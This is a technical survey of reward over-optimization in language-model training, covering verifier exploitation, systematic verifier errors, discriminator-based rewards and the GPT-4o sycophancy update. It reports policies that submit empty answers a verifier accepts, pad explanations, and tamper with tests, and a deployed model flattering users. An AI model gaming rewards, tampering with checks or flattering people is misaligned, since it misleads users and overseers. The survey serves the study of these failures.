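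Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, so a larger reward model mostly delayed the decline and had little effect on the early gains. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer hardly beat chance. Using four times as much data brought an improvement, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

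Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Such errors grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, so they can lower quality without any heavy tail. The experiment may understate the problem, because the reference judge and the reward models came from the same GPT-3 family and could share errors that the scores would not show. Gao and colleagues also considered the policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

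Later work has extended these curves more than overturned them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

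Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in quality is roughly

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that the best of m normally distributed values grows like √(2 log m), and M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), the data cannot support further movement of the policy. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

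Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward model, plain log M did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy and did not test their rule in reinforcement learning.

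### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

In mathematics, developers usually base the reward on a verifier, a program or model that checks an answer against a known solution. Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that the rule-based verifiers they examined rejected 14% of correct answers on average.

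Huang and colleagues therefore added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck answers that the rules rejected. They tried the model both as released and after fine-tuning it for this task. On a fixed set of these difficult cases, fine-tuning raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepts) from 49% to 62%.

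They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against each version. With the rules alone, the policy's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0. Adding the off-the-shelf verifier as a second check raised this to 57.3, but adding the fine-tuned verifier, which was more accurate, raised it only to 55.6. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply. The policy had started submitting answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier was accepting them.

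The policy did not exploit the off-the-shelf verifier in this run, but that verifier could still be fooled. Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on several kinds of deliberately worthless answers. Across six representative kinds, the off-the-shelf verifier accepted between 5% and 26% of the answers, and the fine-tuned one between 11% and 35%. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf verifier's weaknesses.

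Higher accuracy alone was not the cause. xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier with 3 billion parameters, had better precision and recall than either version and accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six kinds of worthless answer. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Unlike the other two, it gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives a policy more to influence. This fits Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, in which answer-only judges usually trained better policies. But xVerify also differs in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

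### Training with an exact measure of quality

GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators in that experiment, but it can still misjudge outputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true quality of every output.

In this task, rules allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool it tries to use and the user's role. The features can combine in 124,416 ways. A policy with 4 billion parameters has to explain a decision by citing the features that produced it. The program finds every minimal set of features that determines the decision, and scores the explanation for including the relevant features and leaving out the rest.

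Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy for 150 steps against versions of this verifier, each with one deliberate flaw, and also scored every output with the exact version. The true score before training was 0.731. In the table, "selection error" is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. Where the table lists two scores, they come from two training runs.

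| Verifier's flaw | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 31% | 0.641 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant features | 13% | 0.692 |
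| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |

A long list of features nearly always satisfies the verifier that only checks whether the features are enough. The policy's lists grew from about six features to 7.5 in one run and from five to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's average score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that ignores reasons instead gave almost every explanation full marks, so the policy had no differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

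A verifier is optimistic if it overrates outputs on average. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage for a given selection error, after allowing for steps in which the policy learned nothing. The difference is smaller in the raw scores, and 15% random misreading harmed the policy about as much as the optimistic flaws did. The flaws differed more clearly in how easily a developer would have noticed them. With 15% misreading, the verifier's own scores ended at 0.515 and 0.346, an obvious sign of trouble, while with the padded lists they ended close to 1.

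The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on the "enough features" verifier always reduced true quality, but only by 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounts for the difference. They trained no model larger than about 4 billion parameters.

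### Random and systematic errors

A verifier can make many random errors and still be useful. Suppose that each time it checks an answer, it independently rejects a right one with probability m and accepts a wrong one with probability f. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, the average reward is 1 − m for right answers and f for wrong ones. The difference, 1 − m − f, is called Youden's J. When both error rates are 15%, J is 0.70, so right answers still get a higher average reward, though the gap is smaller than the 1.00 from an error-free verifier.

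Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much such noise matters when unit tests provide the true score. The best score during training was 0.892 with 5% errors of both kinds, 0.899 with 15%, 0.869 with 30%, 0.851 with 40% and 0.781 with 50%, where the verdict is random. Most settings had a single run, so differences of about 0.01 mean little, but training evidently tolerates random error rates of 15% and perhaps considerably more. The damage from 15% noise in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this, because they applied the noise to each of ten features separately, which corrupted about 80% of the explanations.

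Systematic verifier errors can distort training more than random ones. If a verifier accepts a random 5% of wrong answers, a policy that writes only wrong answers earns an average reward of 0.05. If the verifier instead always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of the wrong answers in the test set, its measured error rate is the same, but a policy that learns to write only that kind earns the full reward every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced systematic errors by hand in a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed down, levelled off early or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor Youden's J predicted which.

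The outcome may depend partly on how many prompts the reward model makes the same error on. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had in the starting policy. Training against a verifier with only two scores, accept and reject, would therefore leave the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones unchanged. Real training differs because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on others, while each prompt on which the verifier rejects it makes it less likely.

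Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed constant while they varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, the average ended at 16.0%, although runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the percentage rose in all ten runs.

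Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier. Both removed the same number of errors, but the policies trained with the repaired verifiers differed in accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. The better repair removed mistakes that the model tended to repeat across problems. It is not known whether this holds in large models, but the experiment gives a plausible reason why studies of verifier noise disagree.

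### KL penalties, early stopping and ensembles

The KL penalty is the usual first defence, but its measured benefit is modest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without it had the same quality at the same KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping early would, and it widened the gap between reward and quality at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

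Early stopping works if someone knows when to stop, but they can't tell from the reward alone. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a policy's answers, and 10% of those accepted are wrong. If training raises these figures to 60% and 30%, the reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 42%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no amount of logging solves this on its own. The training record would look the same if every accepted answer had been right, because the verifier would have given the same verdicts. Their proof covers a record with no outside evidence of correctness; a person who reads a sample of outputs can recognise an empty answer as wrong. Moya and colleagues therefore propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their language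 model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness that had occurred as the reward rose.

Stopping training at the best moment can avoid a collapse and still gain little. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the best snapshot of the policy trained on the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.6, compared with 55.0 from the rules alone. The off-the-shelf verifier delivered a 2.3-point gain.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which can reduce error if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, quality has a variance of 0.64 and error a variance of 0.36. Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.09, so the share of any gain in reward that reflects real quality rises from 64% to 88%. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the share rises only to 74%, and adding more models cannot raise it above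 78%. Reward models trained on the same labels, or built from the same language model, are likely to have many errors in common.

The evidence on ensembles that Aouad and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Coste and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles help mitigate over-optimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs, in which case it is no longer fixed.

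### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Over-optimization has also affected a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so these ratings carry information about quality. But they can also favour agreeable answers, and so systematically overestimate their quality. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.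 In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

This was OpenAI's early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The account is clearer about how the problem got through the company's checks. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they were a poor check on a model that had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings.

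Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later said this was a mistake. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the measured results look good.

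## What does a classifier's accuracy mean when the generator is trained to fool it?

A developer can keep retraining the judge on the policy's newest outputs. The best-studied version of this idea is the generative adversarial network (GAN). Its judge is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell a generator's outputs from reference outputs, such as texts written by people. Nobody has to label the texts by hand, because the developer knows where each one came from. But unlike the labels used to train a preference-based reward model, these labels indicate only a text's origin, so the discriminator's accuracy need not reflect quality.

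### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and tested it on images. A generator G turns random noise into an output, and a discriminator D gives each output x a probability D(x) that it came from the reference data. The two networks train in opposite directions on the same quantity:

min over G, max over D: E_data[ log D(x) ] + E_gen[ log(1 − D(x)) ]

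The first average is over reference outputs and the second is over generated outputs. In practice, the developer alternates between updating the discriminator for one or more steps and updating the generator for one step.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probabilities with which the two sources produce x. That output then contributes

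p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x))

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_gen(x) )

A text that is three times as common in the reference data as in the generator's outputs gets a score of 0.75, regardless of its quality.

Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the reference distribution, at which point D* is ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if the discriminator is optimal at every step and small updates can move the generator's distribution freely, but real networks don't meet these conditions.

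### The best possible accuracy

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of reference and generated texts. The discriminator labels every text in some set A as reference and every other text as generated. It is right about the reference texts inside A and the generated texts outside it, so

accuracy = ½ · P_data(A) + ½ · ( 1 − P_gen(A) ) = ½ + ½ · ( P_data(A) − P_gen(A) )

The best choice of A contains exactly those texts that are likelier under the reference distribution, which are the texts with D* above ½. The bracket is then the sum of all the positive differences p_data(x) − p_gen(x). Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size, and each total is half the sum of the absolute differences. That quantity is the total variation distance:

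TV = ½ · Σ | p_data(x) − p_gen(x) |

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore

½ + ½ · TV

An actual discriminator may be less accurate than the best possible one. Apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 80% on fresh texts shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.6, but an accuracy of 50% is compatible with any distance.

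### The same accuracy from good and bad text

Suppose the reference texts are pharmacists' answers to questions about doses, all of them correct. The table shows four generators, each facing a discriminator.

| Generated answers | Discriminator | Total variation distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the pharmacists' answers | Ideal | 0 | 50% |
| All doses wrong, but lengths match the pharmacists' | Sees only length | 1 | 50% |
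| 96% gibberish, 4% like the pharmacists' answers | Ideal | 0.96 | 98% |
| Like the pharmacists' answers, but 98% end with "Hope this helps!" compared with 2% of theirs | Ideal | 0.96 | 98% |

Very different generators can result in the same classifier accuracy. Accuracy can be 50% with a perfect generator, or with a dangerous one whose answers an ideal classifier would always identify. It can be 98% because a generator writes mostly nonsense, or because it writes correct answers with a harmless verbal habit.

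Suppose the reference answers come from an internet forum, and 20% of both the forum's answers and the generator's recommend a dangerous dose. The forum's answers are informal 90% of the time, and the generator's 10%. In both sets, dangerous doses are equally common in formal and informal answers. The total variation distance is 0.8, so the best possible accuracy is 90%. D* reaches this accuracy using style alone, giving 0.9 to every informal answer and 0.1 to every formal one, regardless of the dose. Given one safe and one dangerous answer from the generator, it would score the safe one higher half the time, counting ties as half. If the generator learns to copy the forum's style, accuracy falls to 50%, but 20% of the generator's answers still recommend a dangerous dose.

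### Discriminators that are too strong or too forgetful

A nearly perfect discriminator can leave the generator with little to learn from, because in the original design the generator's gradient passes through the discriminator. The generator is trained to minimise log(1 − D), where D = σ(s) is the discriminator's output for a generated sample. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so it is 500 times smaller at D = 0.001 than at D = 0.5. Low values of D are typical early in training, when generated outputs are easy to spot. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.999 at D = 0.001.

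A language model picks discrete words, so the gradient cannot pass through them in the same way, and developers usually use the discriminator's output as a reward instead. The difficulty then resembles the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied. If four answers score 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003, taking logarithms widens the largest gap from 0.002 to 1.1. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) use log D as their reward but caution that the argument about slopes doesn't establish any benefit when a policy learns from sampled rewards. A wider gap helps only if it reflects something worth learning. When one feature is enough to identify nearly every generated text, the remaining differences in score may be mostly noise.

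A discriminator that lags behind the generator causes a different problem, which is that the generator's variety collapses. The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the output with the highest score. Retraining the discriminator on only the latest outputs can then make the generator cycle between outputs. Suppose half of the reference texts are in style A and half in style B, while the generator writes only A. The ideal discriminator gives A a score of ⅓ and B a score of 1, so the generator switches to B. Retraining reverses the scores, and the generator switches back.

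Keeping old outputs in the training data dampens the cycle. If half of the generated examples are recent (all A) and half come from a history evenly split between the styles, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.67. The scores still push the generator toward B, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.67 to 0.27.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, did away with the separate discriminator. Their method, SPIN, starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on prompts with reference answers. In each round, the current model p_t writes its own answer y′ to each prompt, and a new model p learns to tell the reference answer y from y′. The new model's score for an answer is

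f(x, y) = λ · log( p(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )

This is the implicit reward from DPO, with λ in place of β and the previous round's model in place of π₀. The training loss is also DPO's, −log σ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ), with the reference answer preferred and the model's own answer rejected. Raising an answer's score makes it more probable, so a single update improves both the discriminator and the generator. The new model then generates the answers for the next round.

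Once p_t matches the data, y and y′ come from the same distribution, and the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y′) is zero whatever the new model is. Because the loss is a convex function of this difference, its average cannot be lower than its value at zero, log 2. Leaving the model unchanged achieves that value, so training can stop. Chen and colleagues also prove that as long as the model differs from the data, some value of λ makes a further change worthwhile. With a sufficiently flexible model, one round produces

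p_new(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

This rule doesn't take the quality of the reference answers into account, so training can work as designed and still make the model worse. Suppose 20% of the reference answers to a prompt are false, but the model answers falsely only 5% of the time. With λ = 2, the next round raises the model's rate of false answers to 10%, the one after that raises it to 14%, and further rounds bring it towards 20%.

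In the experiments, the reference answers were better than the model's, and SPIN improved the model. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, a dataset on which the model had already trained. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset added less than one point. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers limits the result. They describe those answers as human, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the limit here was the output of other language models.

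One example shows what the model can learn this way. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model invented exact percentages, whereas the reference answer said it had no current data. After one round, the model no longer gave percentages. The discriminator did not need to recognize truth, because invented percentages were more common in the model's answers than in the reference data.

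### Early trials of discriminators as judges

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) tested whether training a generator to fool a discriminator produces text that human readers judge to be better. Their model, much smaller than today's language models, generated a question for a marked answer in a passage. The reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the question came from the original dataset. The share of questions that fooled the discriminator rose by 2.5 percentage points when the discriminator was fixed and by 10.8 points when it kept training alongside the generator.

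Human raters then scored 300 questions from 1 to 5. The only discriminator-trained model they rated was also trained with rewards from a question-answering system and a language model.

| Model | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Question-answering and language-model rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| The same rewards plus an adapting discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
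| Questions from the dataset | 4.67 | 4.72 |

In Hosking and Riedel's experiment, the last model fooled the discriminator 10 points more often than the starting model did, but its questions were less fluent and less relevant. The other two rewards had already lowered both ratings, so the discriminator probably did not cause the whole decline. Adding it lowered fluency a little more and raised relevance slightly. Training was stable throughout, but that evidently did not guarantee a useful reward. Hosking and Riedel conclude that the discriminator never learned a useful enough distinction between real and generated questions.

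In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried discriminators on larger models, but did not train a generator against them. They took samples of text from their pretraining data, left a third intact, and replaced another third entirely with text from a 13-billion-parameter language model. For the remaining third, they kept the beginning of each sample and had the same model write the rest. The discriminators judged whether each token (a word or part of a word) was written by a human or a machine.

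The discriminators seemed able to recognise poor text. Yet when the researchers generated 100 samples for each benchmark prompt and ranked them, the discriminators' rankings were much worse than those based on the language model's own probabilities. Askell and colleagues explain this with the formula for the ideal discriminator, D*. Suppose people continue a sentence with one word 60% of the time and a second word 2% of the time, while the language model uses them 50% and 0.5% of the time. The ideal discriminator gives the first word 0.55 and the second 0.80, even though people use the first 30 times as often. Its score depends on how much the model underuses a word compared with people, so a poor choice can still score highly.

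Rearranging the formula recovers the human probability:

p_human = p_model · D / (1 − D)

For the two words this gives 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.005 × 4 = 0.02. Ranking by this combination improved on ranking by the language model alone. The larger discriminators were more accurate overall at detecting whether text came from a human or a machine, but less accurate on the tokens immediately after the switch from human to machine text.

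### Adding a verifier

Two methods from July 2026 use discriminators that adapt to current language models. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine a discriminator with a verifier. An answer that fails the verifier gets zero reward, and one that passes gets a reward of D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The verifier is used to check correctness, and the discriminator to assess how closely the answer resembles the reference in all other respects.

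With an ideal discriminator, the average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average D of the passing answers, which is at most ½. A policy that always passes but averages D = 0.1 earns 0.10, while one that passes 60% of the time with answers indistinguishable from the reference earns 0.30. Damani and colleagues describe correctness as the primary objective under this reward. Wrong answers do earn nothing, but a policy can still gain by giving up some accuracy to resemble the reference more closely.

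Their first task was fixing faulty programs, with human programmers' fixes as the reference. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone achieved similar accuracy, but the policy tended to rewrite whole programs. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues reason that a discriminator able to recognise correct fixes would have raised accuracy by itself. Their discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not how to tell whether a fix works.

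In story writing, a language model's comparisons of the policy's stories with human ones replaced the verifier. The policy's win rate against human stories, as judged by a different model, GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the comparisons alone gave a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories. More than half of them were ominous in tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to the human ones in style but barely improved the win rate.

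In the third task, the policy was meant to solve arithmetic puzzles, but the verifier was flawed and also passed answers that tampered with the test. Training on this verifier alone led to tampering in more than 96% of answers, with or without a KL penalty. Adding the discriminator reduced tampering to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Tampering still rose early in training, around step 30, before falling. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to use it to identify the policy's answers.

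GAN theory does not fully account for this success. The reference answers came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them also tampered with the test, so a policy that matched them perfectly would tamper 10% of the time. Because the policy tampered only 1% of the time, an ideal discriminator would give a tampered answer a score of roughly 0.9 and an honest one just under 0.5. The low rate therefore probably depended on the actual discriminator or the policy's training falling short of the ideal, and it would be risky to expect the same from every run.

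Damani and colleagues took several steps to keep training stable. They trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. The policy answers it received had all passed the verifier, so it could not succeed merely by detecting wrong ones. Half of these answers were recent and half were a random sample of all those so far, to limit forgetting and cycling. They also stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reached 80%. Under such a rule, steady accuracy during training partly reflects the chosen threshold, so it is a poor measure of the generator's progress.

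When the discriminator received full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator instead received a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

### Training without a verifier

Wiliński and colleagues had no verifier. Their method, PARED, restricts the discriminator to eight features of an answer, namely its length, five measures of topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model. They instructed GPT-5.1 to write some reference answers for adults and some for children, and used a separate discriminator for each audience. Harmlessness can affect the reward only because the researchers measured it separately and chose reference answers with safety in mind.

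The researchers first tested the discriminators on answers from another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The discriminators scored a reference answer above one of that model's answers in 83% of random pairs for adults and 91% for children. This percentage is the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used the discriminators to pick the best of 16 answers from gpt-oss-20b. The chosen answer beat a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults, which is within the margin of error, and 63% for children. They point out that selection requires telling apart answers from the same model, and that the 16 candidates were often very similar. In another test, both sets of answers came from GPT-5.1, with and without the special instructions, and the AUC was only 68%. Differences between the two models' writing probably contributed a good deal to the higher AUCs in the first test.

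Retraining the discriminator made a large difference when it supplied the reward. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reference answers. The fine-tuned model beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They then continued training it with GRPO, using either a frozen discriminator or one that they refitted to recent outputs.

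| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length by the end (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC by the end | 7.6% | about 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be reference answers, so the policy kept making its answers longer. By the end, the policy's answers outscored the reference answers in about 92% of pairs, and training had undone much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Refitting the discriminator prevented this, as did removing length from its features. With length removed, the frozen and refitted versions won 83.7% and 84.6% of comparisons. A developer has to know about a weak feature to remove it, but refitting can help even when nobody has noticed the feature.

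The policy's answers moved further from the reference answers during this training, even though the discriminator's AUC was only 54%, near chance. A direct measure of the distance between the features of the two sets of answers tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The discriminator could only detect differences in the averages of the features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it missed other changes. Judged quality improved over the same training.

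The results were less favourable for a model from Google's Gemma family. Fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons with the original Gemma model, but using the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly as the reward won 75.9%. For Qwen, fine-tuning followed by PARED did better, winning 85.8% of comparisons, while using the average score won 73.8%. Wiliński and colleagues caution that they relied on a single judge model, whose preferences for style or length may account for part of the gains.

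## Does training the reward model alongside the language model keep it accurate?

Developers can combine a reward model, which learns which texts people prefer, with a discriminator, which learns where a text came from. They do this by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers and, at the same time, on pairs that people have labelled. They hope this will keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. How well it works depends on who or what decides which of the new answers are bad.

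### Adversarial Preference Optimization

Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, turned RLHF into a game. The policy tries to raise its scores, and the reward model tries to score a set of "golden" answers above the policy's answers:

min over r, max over π: E_policy[ r(x, y) ] − E_golden[ r(x, y) ]

subject to KL( π ‖ π₀ ) < η₁ and KL( P ‖ Q ) < η₂

The limit η₁ keeps the policy π near its starting point π₀, as in ordinary RLHF. The limit η₂ keeps Q near P, where P is the true probability that people prefer one answer to another and Q is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from the reward model's scores. Without η₂, the reward model would be a plain discriminator and could widen the score gap between golden and policy answers indefinitely by scaling up all its scores.

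The divergence for the reward model splits into two parts:

KL( P ‖ Q ) = E_P[ log P ] − E_P[ log Q ]

E_P[ log P ] does not depend on the reward model, and −E_P[ log Q ] is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on human preference pairs. Keeping the divergence small therefore just means continuing to train on human pairs. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the difference in average scores with a Bradley-Terry loss in which the golden answer always wins. The reward model minimises

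loss(golden answer over policy answer) + β₂ · loss(human pairs)

where β₂ sets the weight of the human pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss makes training steadier because its gradient fades as the gap between two scores grows. At a gap of 4 points the gradient is 1 − σ(4), or about 0.02, whereas the original objective pushes the scores apart with a constant strength of 1.

The human pairs came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which labellers chose the better of two answers to each prompt. Cheng and colleagues set aside 20,000 training prompts for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy. GPT-4 wrote the golden answers to the 20,000 prompts because paying people to write them would have cost too much.

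In each round, the policy first answers the reward model's prompts, and the reward model trains on those answers along with the golden answers and the human pairs. The reward model then stays fixed while the policy writes four answers to each of its own prompts and trains on the resulting scores. The researchers ran three rounds only with the simplest policy method, rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on its highest-scoring answers. They tried two other methods, including DPO, for one round each.

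All the reward models had 7 billion parameters. The main version started again from the base language model in every round, while a sequential version continued from the previous round's reward model. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error on the HH test set, which has about 4,700 pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
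| Main version, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Main version, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| Main version, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Sequential version, round 1 | 64.2% | 0.057 |
| Sequential version, round 2 | 63.6% | 0.087 |
| Sequential version, round 3 | 64.2% | 0.093 |
| Round 1 without the human pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Round 1 with the original objective | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| More training on the human pairs alone | 63.5% | 0.041 |

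The reward model's accuracy rose by 4.5 points over three rounds, but its probabilities became less reliable. Removing the human pairs cut accuracy to 56.6%, and Cheng and colleagues found the resulting model too poor to train a policy. Learning to tell GPT-4's answers from those of a 7-billion-parameter model evidently does little to help a reward model predict which of two ordinary answers people prefer.

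### What the rise in accuracy shows

Most of the improvement, 3.7 of the 4.5 points, came before any co-training. In round 1, the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers, and that policy had not yet trained on the reward model's scores. Only the remaining 0.8 points could come from the two models adapting to each other, and the standard error on a test set of this size is about 0.7 points. Accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 pairs rose by a similar amount after round 1, from 66.0% to 66.7%, so the effect may be real, but it is small.

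Adding human labels helped much more. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on the whole HH training set, which has more than four times as many human pairs, and it reached 72.3% accuracy with a calibration error of only 0.010.

The test pairs also have little bearing on the problem co-training is meant to solve, because they come from the original HH dataset and contain no answers from the policies in the experiment. Cheng and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy on newly labelled answers from the trained policies.

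The test set is about half helpfulness and half harmlessness, and the published figures combine them. An overall accuracy of 67.5% could mean 67.5% on both, or 80% on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness. There is some reason to worry about the second possibility because of how some of the golden answers were produced. About 5,000 requests to GPT-4 failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules, and the researchers filled these gaps with a few stock refusals chosen at random. On those prompts, the reward model learned to prefer a stock refusal to anything the policy writes, including a careful refusal in different words, so it could get these pairs right by recognising a phrase.

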